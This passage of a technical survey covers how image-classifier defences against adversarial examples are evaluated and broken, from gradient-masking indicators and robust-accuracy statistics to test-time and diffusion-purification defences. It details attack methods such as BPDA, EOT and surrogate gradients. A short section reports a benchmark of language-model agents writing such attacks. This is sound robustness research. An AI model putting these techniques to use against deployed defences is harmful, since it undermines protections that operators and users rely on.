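| Indicator | What it detects | Repair | Where a filter would trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA | Colour rounding, JPEG |
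| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more between almost identical images | EOT | Random crops, pixel deflection |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later, harmless one | Return the best image | Any filter, if the attack code has this fault |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More or larger steps | Any filter, if the attack is too short |
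| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in but not the defended network | Attack the full defence | Any filter left out of the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss | A mean filter attacked through a poor stand-in |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, which returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the network. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a demonstration by the software project SecML-Torch, shows the effect on the k-winners-take-all defence. Accuracy was 100% when PGD returned its last image, 60% when it kept the best one and 20% with averaged gradients. The demonstration used only five images, so it shows how the fault works but is a poor measure of its size.

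Transfer failure is the most revealing indicator for filters. In the 2019 study by Tang and colleagues, anisotropic diffusion restored 72.2% of images that PGD had attacked without the filter, which the study counted as the filter's success. Each restored image that had fooled the unfiltered network would trigger this indicator, so Pintor and colleagues would count it as a failure of the attack.

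Pintor and colleagues retested a defence that uses JPEG compression. Its inventors had run DeepFool on the network without the compression and transferred the resulting images to the defended network. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this attack, accuracy was 74%, and the transfer indicator was active on 78% of images. They then switched to PGD and used BPDA to include the compression, and accuracy fell to about 1%. Part of the drop came from replacing DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, with an attack that continues further. The network also had an extra layer that hindered gradients, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of JPEG compression.

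The repairs to the attack also worked against Guo and colleagues' random input transformations, reducing accuracy from 32% to 0%. Auto-PGD, which did not average over the randomness, left accuracy at 12%.

An alert does not prove that a defence is weak. Pintor and colleagues also checked six networks known for their robustness, most of them from RobustBench, and Auto-PGD failed on some images for each network even with no limit on how much it could change them. They called these evaluations unreliable but did not report a stronger attack on any of the six. A defence that triggers no alert may still be weak, since the indicators only cover known faults. The most important repair for tests of filters is to adapt the attack to the defence, which is also one of the hardest to automate.

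### Counting images

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 100 images. The first fools the model on images 1 to 50, and the second fools it on images 51 to 100. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, so a paper that reports the best single attack would give 50% robust accuracy. But an attacker could run both and fool the model on every image, so taking the worst case for each image gives 0%.

In symbols, let $c_a(i)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if not. Then

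$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(i).$$

The left side is the worst case per image, which the 2019 checklist recommends and AutoAttack reports. It cannot rise as the tester adds attacks. In the filter tests where longer PGD attacks did less damage, this measure would remove the apparent recovery, because an image misclassified after 20 steps would still count as a failure.

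The gap tends to be small when one of the attacks is strong. Across Croce and Hein's 49 networks, accuracy under the worst case for each image was never more than 2.2 points below accuracy under the best single attack. The gap matters more when all the attacks are mediocre and fail on different images.

If a tester runs a random defence many times on each image and records a failure whenever one run goes wrong, the defence's ordinary random errors look like successful attacks. Croce and Hein avoided this by choosing, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs. A tester who wants to model a persistent attacker can count any single failure, but then has to state the number of tries.

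The number of images also limits how precise a score can be. For a random sample of $n$ images and a measured accuracy of $p$, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 100 images, 4 with 500, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. A filter that scores 54% on 100 images has therefore not been shown to beat one that scores 48% on another 100. The formula for this margin is unreliable near 0% accuracy. If an attack fools the model on all 100 images, accuracy on the full dataset could still be as high as about 3%.

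Testing two filters on the same images can measure the difference between them more precisely than either filter's own score, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 20 out of 500 images, and the first filter is right on 15 and the second on 5. The first filter then scores 2 points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the difference is probably real, even though each filter's own score has a margin of 4 points.

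The margin of error accounts only for chance in which images are sampled. It does not account for hand-picked images, as the subsets of more than 20,000 in the 2019 study showed, or for a weak attack. A test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with an attack that ignores the filter would measure accuracy very precisely, but it would not show how the defence performs against an attack that takes the filter into account.

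### Language models that write attacks

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill, and skilled researchers have little reason to do it. Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-examined them. Researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence publishable, so most attack papers break many at once, and a minor filter may never be tested independently.

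*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could break defences. The model receives a paper describing a defence and the defence's code, and has to produce adversarial images that beat it. Scoring is simple because the tester only has to run the defended network on the images.

To build the benchmark, they searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, often because it depended on outdated software. They got defences from 46 papers working. Publishing code, as the 2019 checklist asks, evidently doesn't keep a defence testable if nobody maintains the code. The final set has 51 real implementations, plus 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises.

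An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The model that did best on the real defences succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The exercises came from the same kind of research as the real defences, so the untidy code of the real defences seems to have caused much of the difficulty. Giving a model the paper that had already broken a defence did not help much. These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026.

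Tramèr and colleagues' doubts about automated tools concerned fixed programs such as AutoAttack. They do not fully apply to a language model, which can read about a new filter, identify that it rounds colours and write a BPDA attack for it. If the attack succeeds, anyone can confirm this by checking the images, without having to trust the model. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, and would need the same checks as one written by a person.

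Fixed attack suites remain in use, increasingly as a first step. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector by generating candidate images with AutoAttack and then refining them with 80 steps of PGD aimed at both the classifier and the detector. They also ran PGD and Auto-PGD directly on both. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the three procedures got between 57.1% and 57.5% of their successful adversarial examples past the detector. All three rely on similar gradient steps, and according to the 2019 checklist, nearly identical attacks add little, so this close agreement may provide only limited reassurance.

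An $L_2$ attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, with a budget of 3.0, got 95.6% of its adversarial examples past the same detector on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, which has larger images, it got only 37.6% past, compared with about 51% for the other attacks. The size of the budgets may explain the reversal. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ change of at most 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image but 5.2 on an STL-10 image at its original size, so the $L_2$ attack had the larger budget only on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far present the $L_2$ results as a limitation of their detector, which is how a test with several norms should be used.

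Even so, image classifiers are an easier case than large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the field's move to language models has made its problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A chatbot's answer can be partly harmful, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. A norm limits how far an attacker may change an image, but nobody has an agreed measure of how far an attacker may reword a request. Rando and colleagues add that progress was slow even on small image perturbations, and that careless testing often held it back.

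### Do the rules ask too much?

A team that adds a simple filter to an existing classifier may find these rules excessive. It may only want to stop people who download adversarial images or run public attack code without much thought, and a filter that defeats most of these attempts has some value. The team may also have no attack expert and little computing time. RobustBench won't accept the result if the defence uses random crops.

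The rules depend on what a defence claims to do. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam detector whose attackers cannot see the model needs a very different test from a self-driving car's vision system. A team can state, for example, that its attacker has no access to the weights and may submit only 1,000 images, then test the defence against that attacker. But they reject the assumption that the attacker does not know about the defence.

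For most smoothing filters, the extra work is also small. A mean or median filter adds one fast operation to each step of PGD, and BPDA for colour rounding takes only a few lines of code. Defences that are random or take many steps require more work, because the tester has to run them hundreds or thousands of times for each image.

Researchers can still establish a small benefit under these rules. Pérez and colleagues gained two points by averaging over flips and crops. Many filters had gained far more in weaker tests, but this result is much better supported because AutoAttack was run against the whole system.

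The complaint about RobustBench is fairer. Its exclusions make the ranking more reliable, but they leave an honest team with a random filter no standard place to report a modest result. The team can still publish its code, report accuracy under attack with and without the filter, and invite others to test the defence with better attacks.

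## Defences that adjust to each input, 2021 to 2026

In the 2019 ImageNet study, choosing the best filter strength for each attacked image would have corrected more images than any single strength, but that choice required the correct labels. Input-adaptive defences try to make a similar gain without the labels by setting their strength or running an optimisation separately for each image. RobustBench excludes defences that run such an optimisation, so there was no standard test for those defences.

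Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None improved significantly on a static defence, which treats every image the same way.

### Why adjusting might help

In slides on the study, Croce and colleagues list two hoped-for benefits. A defence could correct attacked images and leave clean ones almost unchanged, which would preserve accuracy on clean images. It could also fit the correction to the particular attack. Similar methods had already helped networks cope with natural changes in images, so it was reasonable to try them against attacks.

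The defence also runs after the attacker has finished the image, but an attacker who has the code can predict the adjustment and attack it together with the network, as with a filter. Adjusting after the attack therefore helps only if it leaves fewer adversarial examples within the attacker's budget.

### What the defences change

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, put a layer in front of the classifier that runs an attack in reverse:

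1. Classify the incoming image and note the predicted label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label, and move every colour value by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat the second step once, then classify the result.

If the network gives a clean photograph of a cat a 55% probability of "cat", the two steps might raise this to 99%. But if it gives an attacked photograph of a cat a 55% probability of "dog", the same steps might raise the probability of "dog" to 99%. The layer almost never changes a label, so it has almost no effect on clean accuracy, but it also can't correct an image that the network already misclassifies.

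The layer can still hinder an attacker who works through it, because small changes to the image barely affect the final scores. With 10,000 queries, NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from those scores, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.8%, but only to 72.7% with the layer in place. Alfarra and colleagues also proved that the layer can stop SimBA, an attack that tries one small step at a time and keeps those that raise the loss. Their proof assumes that the layer steps back along the same direction the attack just tried. In that case, the adversarial examples still exist, but the attack fails to find them.

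Other defences adjust the network. Closed-loop control, by Chen and colleagues, first learns which combinations of internal values clean training images produce at each layer. For each new image, it uses gradient descent to choose offsets to the layers' outputs that bring the internal values closer to those combinations. The network then makes its prediction with the offsets added.

Suppose a layer has only two values, and clean images always make them equal. An attacked image produces 1.4 and 0.6. The nearest equal pair is 1.0 and 1.0, so the defence adds offsets of −0.4 and +0.4. An attacker who knows this can aim for 1.4 and 1.4, and the defence will not change either value.

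TETRA, by Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, tries to turn the image into every class in turn. For each class $i$, it takes 30 gradient steps to find a change $\delta_i$ that minimises

$$L(f(x+\delta_i), i) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta_i\|_2^2.$$

The first term makes the image look more like class $i$ to the network, and the second keeps the change small. TETRA then returns the class with the smallest $\|\delta_i\|_2$, on the assumption that an image needs the least change to become a good example of its true class.

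If an attacker has altered an image of a cat just enough for the network to label it "horse", TETRA might need a change of size 1.1 to make it a convincing cat, 1.4 for a convincing horse and 3.0 for a truck. It would answer "cat", the class that needs the smallest change. The method needs an adversarially trained network because following such a network's gradients tends to add features that people also recognise as belonging to the class.

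On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, TETRA would need 30,000 gradient computations per image. A faster version, FETRA, uses only the network's 20 most likely classes, so it needs 600.

### Nine defences under new attacks

Croce and colleagues attacked each defence with full knowledge of how it worked. The table lists each defence by the first author of the paper that proposed it. Accuracy is for CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen's defence. The last column compares each defence's running time with that of the network alone.

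| Defence | What it does for each image | Claimed | After new attacks | Network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Runs internal values through an equation with stable end points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu | Changes the image to raise the total loss over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra | Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
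| Hwang | Changes the image until a detector finds it less suspicious | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | Changes the image until altered views of it have similar features | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Chen | Corrects internal values | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi | Changes the image until two altered copies get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian | Takes one step towards what a detector considers clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
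| Yoon | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first five defences used a network that was already robust. One left the network's accuracy unchanged and four lowered it. Some of these losses are only one or two points, and most of the tests used 1,000 images, so the evidence of harm is strongest for Hwang's defence, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The other four defences improved their networks' accuracy, which was very low to begin with. Yoon's did best, but its 33.7% was still well below the accuracy of the robust networks with no test-time defence.

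Hwang's defence appeared to help on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where it raised a weak network's accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack cut this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

Croce and colleagues had to compromise when testing two of the defences. They could not reproduce Chen's reported 50%. Their own copy reached 34.5% under the same kind of test that Chen used. Mao's defence compares each image with others in the same batch, and Croce and colleagues had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened the defence. They also let the attacker alter the whole batch, but when they hid the comparison images from the attacker, the defence still did no better than the network alone.

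### How the original tests went wrong

Several researchers had tested their defences by running AutoAttack on the undefended network and passing the resulting images through the defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if its attack fails or if the network already misclassifies it. This does not affect tests of the network itself, but it means that most of the "attacked" images used to test a defence on a robust network are clean. Kang's defence scored 60.9% on images produced this way. When Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to maximise the loss on every image, even where the network's answer stayed correct, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

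TETRA's scores may have the same problem, since Blau and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the network alone. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 91.1% of clean images correctly and 65.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so the attack succeeded on only 25.2% of images. If they used AutoAttack's default settings, TETRA received the other three quarters unaltered. TETRA raised accuracy under this attack to 72.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 88.2%. Blau and colleagues designed an attack on FETRA that pushes the correct class out of the top 20, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 2.5 points. But this attack targets FETRA's shortlist of classes, not the comparison of distances that both versions rely on.

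An attacker can weaken the defence from Chen and colleagues without forcing its offsets to zero or computing gradients through its optimisation. They had argued that the first was necessary and the second too hard, which would make an attack impractical. But the defence adds the offsets to the internal values, so an attacker can treat them as fixed at each step and compute the gradient of the final prediction. This attack cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and switching to Auto-PGD cut it to 5.6%.

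To attack Shi's defence, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the intermediate images that the defence's optimisation produced, so that the attack pushed all of them towards a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues had tested their own defence with BPDA, replacing the defence with the identity function when computing gradients, even though the true gradient was available. Using the true gradient, averaged over 200 noise draws at each step, cut accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%.

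The anti-adversary layer did not improve accuracy against RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels. Accuracy was 66.6% with or without the layer. Adversarial images made against the network alone lowered accuracy to 63.7%, again with or without the layer. Croce and colleagues point out that Alfarra and colleagues had already noted this weakness to transferred images. But Alfarra and colleagues also argued that black-box attacks were more realistic. The RayS result weakens that argument, because an attacker who receives misleading scores can ignore them and use the labels.

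### Advice for testing

Croce and colleagues added several steps to the 2019 checklist for defences of this kind:

- Transfer attacks from the static network, and from other networks too. Include altered images that raised the loss but did not change the label.
- Run black-box attacks on the network with and without the defence. If the defence works, it should do better than the network alone.
- Run a strong gradient-based attack through the whole defence wherever possible, with several losses and restarts.
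- If the gradients fail, try BPDA with more than one stand-in, including the average over intermediate images.

- Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than the attacks that ignore the defence.

Hwang's original test failed the last check. The attack that accounted for the defence did no more damage than the one that ignored it, which should have been a warning.

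They also want any gain weighed against the extra computation. An operator who can accept 407 times the running time could instead run a much larger network. They suggest that the extra computation might become an advantage if each second it added for the defender made far more work for the attacker, but none of the nine defences was shown to achieve this.

### ET3's proof and what it assumes

Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, proposed energy-guided test-time transformation (ET3), which is faster than most of the nine defences and comes with a proof. For an image with logits $f(x)_k$, they define the energy as

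$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(f(x)_k).$$

ET3 takes one or two gradient steps that lower the energy, keeping the total change to the image within its own $L_2$ budget, and then classifies the result. Lowering the energy raises the logits, and each class contributes to the change in proportion to its current probability and the length of its logit's gradient. The anti-adversary layer reinforces only the predicted label, whereas ET3 can change the label if another class's logit has a much longer gradient.

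The theorem covers a classifier with two classes. Let $r$ be the correct logit minus the wrong one, which is negative if the image is misclassified. Let $g_y$ and $g_w$ be the gradients of the correct and wrong logits, $p_y$ and $p_w$ their probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ the defence's budget. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Both logits are linear within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the image.
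2. The budget is large enough: $\varepsilon > -2r/\|g_y\|$.
3. The correct class pulls harder: $p_y\|g_y\| > C\,p_w\|g_w\|$ for some

$$C > \max\left(\frac{e^{|r|}\,\varepsilon\|g_y\|}{\varepsilon\|g_y\| + 2r},\; 1\right).$$

If all three hold, one step of the right size stays within the budget and gives the correct label, whether or not someone has attacked the image.

Suppose an attacked image has logits of 1.0 for the correct class and 1.5 for the wrong one, so the probabilities are 38% and 62%. The gradients of these logits have lengths 4 and 1 and are at right angles, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The third assumption then requires the correct class's gradient, weighted by its probability, to be at least 2.2 times as long as the wrong class's weighted gradient, and it is about 2.4 times as long. The step in the theorem raises the correct logit to about 3.8 and the wrong one to 1.8, which corrects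 the prediction. If the gradient lengths were swapped, the step would mostly raise the wrong logit and make the mistake worse.

Mirza and colleagues give a reason to expect the favourable case. An attack that lowers the correct logit moves the input against that logit's gradient, so moving along the gradient takes the input back towards where it started. In a test with a robust ImageNet network and 1,000 randomly chosen images, ET3 correctly classified most of the images on which the correct class had the stronger influence on the adjustment. They also describe a simple two-layer network, for data in well-separated clusters, that meets the assumptions with high probability.

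The guarantee is much weaker than a certified radius. An operator cannot check the second and third assumptions for an incoming image, because both depend on the correct label. The theorem also applies only to the given image, not to every image an attacker could make from it. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a change that gives the wrong class the stronger pull, and the proof does not rule out such a change.

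### ET3 under defence-aware attacks

Mirza and colleagues tested ET3 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. Against attacks on the network alone, ET3 raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.4% to 46.2%. They then ran Auto-PGD with BPDA through the defence, added adversarial images made against the network alone, and counted an image as a failure if either attack succeeded. Accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 34.96% for the network alone under AutoAttack, so about three quarters of the apparent gain had disappeared. ET3 also lowered clean accuracy from 64.0% to 63.1%.

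The remaining gain of 2.7 points may also be slightly too high. In their supplement, Mirza and colleagues report 35.2% accuracy for the network alone under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. If the ET3 result comes from the same sample, the gain is 2.5 points.

A stronger attack might reduce it further. Mirza and colleagues used BPDA because they found that gradients through the repeated steps were unstable and took too much memory. Those problems justify BPDA less well for a defence with one or two steps than for one with 40, and Croce and colleagues had computed the true gradient through Qian's single step. A natural next test would be to compute the true gradient through one-step ET3 and also run a label-only attack such as RayS.

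They also attacked LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. With an ordinary image encoder, ET3 raised the average score over four tasks from 0.9 to 16.7 when the attack did not account for ET3, but only to 4.5 when it did. With adversarially trained encoders, ET3 still raised the score by about 7 to 9 points when the attack accounted for it. ET3 therefore seems to add to a network's existing robustness but to provide little of its own. Two steps of ET3 added only 7.7% to LLaVA's running time.

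### Certifying a defence that adapts

Randomised smoothing can avoid the contest between attacks and defences, but its basic certificate assumes that the system treats every image the same way. Choosing a noise level for each image invalidates the proof, because an attacker's change to the image may also change the choice. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) includes the choice in the proof, using the accounting methods of differential privacy.

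An attacker's change $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\mu = \|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations. If $\mu$ is small, nobody can easily tell from a noisy copy whether the image was changed. Anything the system computes from the noisy copy alone leaves $\mu$ unchanged. If the system takes several noisy measurements, their values of $\mu$ combine as

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots + \mu_k^2},$$

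even if the earlier results decide what the system measures next. The usual formula for the certified radius then applies to the whole process, with a combined noise level given by $1/\sigma^2 = \sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2$. Two measurements with $\sigma_i = 0.707$ reveal as much as one with $\sigma = 0.5$. Adapting the second measurement to the first carries no penalty in the certificate.

Lyu and colleagues used this in a system with two steps. First, a network takes a very noisy copy of the image and predicts a mask, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 by how much it matters. The system then multiplies the original image by the mask, adds fresh noise, combines the two noisy versions and classifies the result. As in ordinary smoothing, it repeats the process many times and takes a vote.

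Masking helps because an $L_\infty$ attacker can change each value by only a limited amount. If the mask keeps a quarter of the values, the largest possible $L_2$ change halves, so half as much noise gives the same protection. This does not work against an $L_2$ attacker, who could put the entire change into the values the mask keeps.

The benefit depends on how much of the picture is irrelevant. In a test of whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3% at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.004, which is about one brightness step. On ImageNet, the gain was at most 1.6 points. Certifying a small CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12. These results required training the classifier together with the mask network. When Lyu and colleagues kept an existing noise-trained classifier and trained only the mask network, certified accuracy on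 ImageNet stayed close to that of ordinary smoothing.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* extends the method to many steps. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a picture. At each step the model predicts the finished picture $\hat{x}$, and the system shifts this prediction towards the real image to get $(1-s)\hat{x} + s\,x$, where $s$ is the guidance strength. It then adds noise again, which partly hides the information it took from the real image.

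The amount of noise at each step depends on the earlier steps, so the sum of the $\mu^2$ values isn't known in advance. The system instead uses a privacy filter, which sets a limit on this sum for each pixel at the start. It subtracts the $\mu^2$ of each guided step from the limit and stops consulting the image when the next step would exceed what remains. The diffusion model can then finish the picture alone. The certified radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing with noise level $\sigma$.

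The paper describes the limit inconsistently. The proof needs a starting total of $1/\sigma^2$, but the printed algorithm uses $1/\sigma$. The two agree at $\sigma = 1$, but at higher noise levels the printed version would allow too much guidance, and the certificates would overstate robustness. If this is only a misprint, the certificates remain valid.

The measured gains are small. The table gives the percentage of 250 ImageNet images that each method classified correctly and certified to some radius above zero. DensePure is an earlier diffusion method that does not use the original image after adding noise to it.

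| Method | $\sigma = 1.0$ | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive version, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

At the two higher noise levels, the adaptive version beat DensePure by three images and two images.

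## Denoising with diffusion models, 2021 to 2026

Diffusion models, the image generators that serve as denoisers in certified smoothing, can also clean up attacked images in a defence called purification, which provides no certificate. The operator adds enough noise to the incoming image to mask a small adversarial change. The model then removes the noise and, ideally, the change, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

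Yoon and colleagues' 2021 defence, one of the nine that Croce and colleagues attacked, was an early method related to diffusion denoising. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the standard version, which uses existing diffusion models and classifiers without retraining either.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure measures noise by a time $t$, from 0 for the incoming image to 1 for pure noise. It first takes the attacked image $x_a$ straight to a chosen time $t^*$:

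$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta$ is the rate at which noise replaces the picture. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1. With the usual $\beta$, this makes $\alpha$ about 0.90, so the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. If an attacker has raised a pixel from 0.40 to 0.46, the first step scales these values to 0.38 and 0.44, then adds random noise of typical size 0.32 to either one.

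The model then works back to time 0 in small steps of length $\Delta$:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\Delta\,\big[\hat{x} + 2 s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\; z.$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more like a real one. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results. If going all the way from noise to a picture takes 1,000 steps, starting from $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100.

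Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images get closer as $t$ grows, but at $t^* = 0.1$ they can still be far apart. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 allowed shifts the mean of the noisy copies by about ten standard deviations of the noise. The noise hides the change to any single value but not the pattern across all of them, and the denoiser may respond to that pattern.

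A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $C$ depends on the number of pixels and $C_s$ on the network. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which fits the observation that too much noise loses the object. But the limit is lowest at $t^* = 0$, where DiffPure does nothing, so the theorem cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

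### How much noise to add

The time $t^*$ acts like a filter's strength. In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. As with the filters of 2017, the best setting depended on the attack: 0.075 for $L_\infty$ attacks, 0.1 for $L_2$ attacks and 0.15 for an attack that bends the image slightly.

The amount of noise that gave the most robustness also depended on the strength of the attack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger $L_\infty$ attack and found that robustness peaked at 200 of 1,000 noise steps ($t^* = 0.2$). They used only five denoising steps, which may also have moved the peak. *DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate amount of noise worked best, but in *ADBM* (2024) robustness kept rising with more noise over the whole range tested.

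DiffPure's original scores were high for 2022. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70.64% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.89% for the adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was also higher in both comparisons. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images from each dataset because attacking through the denoiser took so much computation.

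### Gradients through a hundred steps

Attacking DiffPure directly requires knowing how each pixel of the input image affects the classifier's answer after 100 steps, each a pass through a large network. The usual way to compute this gradient stores the internal values from every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

Most earlier tests of purification used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the purifier, treating it as the identity in the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation suits mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image almost unchanged, but works poorly for a diffusion model, which redraws parts of the image. DiffPure's own results also suggest that BPDA is too weak a test, with 81.40% accuracy under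 BPDA and 70.64% under AutoAttack.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to carry the gradient back through the process. It needs no more memory for 100 steps than for one, but its gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The whole calculation then fits in memory, so the attacker can compute gradients in the ordinary way. Under the same attack, PGD with EOT, the unchanged DiffPure defence had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate.

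They also found that AutoAttack was a weaker test of randomised purifiers than PGD with EOT. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. They recommended PGD with EOT, with gradients computed through the full purification process if memory allows and through a surrogate otherwise. Under this attack, Yoon and colleagues' defence had an accuracy of 33.48%, close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had found independently.

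A weak attack can also lead researchers to choose the wrong design. GDMP, a purifier from 2022, guides each denoising step towards the incoming image so that the result keeps its content. Lee and Kim compared two kinds of guidance with none, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
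| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, guiding the denoiser with the input image seems to raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy. Under the stronger attack, the loss is very large, probably because the guiding image contains the attacker's change.

Nie and colleagues had also reported that adding DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found that it lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 noise steps and to 52.97% with 200.

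### One run or ten

Running a purifier once per attacked image does not show whether its errors are consistent or random. Suppose two purifiers each score 50% on such a test, the first because it always classifies the same half of the images correctly, and the second because it has an independent 50% chance of classifying any image correctly on each run. If an attacker can submit each image ten times, the first purifier still classifies 50% of the images correctly every time, while the second does so for only $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of them.

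*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) purified each attacked image ten times and reported the average accuracy over the runs and the share of images classified correctly in all ten. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these figures were 42.54% and 22.66%. Another 46.3% of images were classified correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

Average accuracy is the relevant figure when an attacker gets one try, while the stricter figure, which requires all ten runs to be right, applies when the attacker can keep trying, for example at a login page. But the stricter figure is also lowered by random mistakes that happen without an attack. On clean images, DiffPure was right 90.98% of the time on average, but right in all ten runs on only 76.56% of images. The fall to 22.66% should therefore be measured from 76.56%.

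Wang and colleagues also changed the attack. They argued that different runs of a purifier can have different weaknesses, so the gradients that EOT averages may pull against each other. DiffHammer concentrates on runs that one perturbation could defeat together:

1. Purify the current image ten times and compute the gradient of the loss at each purified picture. This is cheap because it stops short of the purifier.
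2. Estimate which runs share a weakness, and give their gradients more weight.
3. Send the weighted total back through one representative run of the purifier, and use the result for the next PGD or AutoAttack step.

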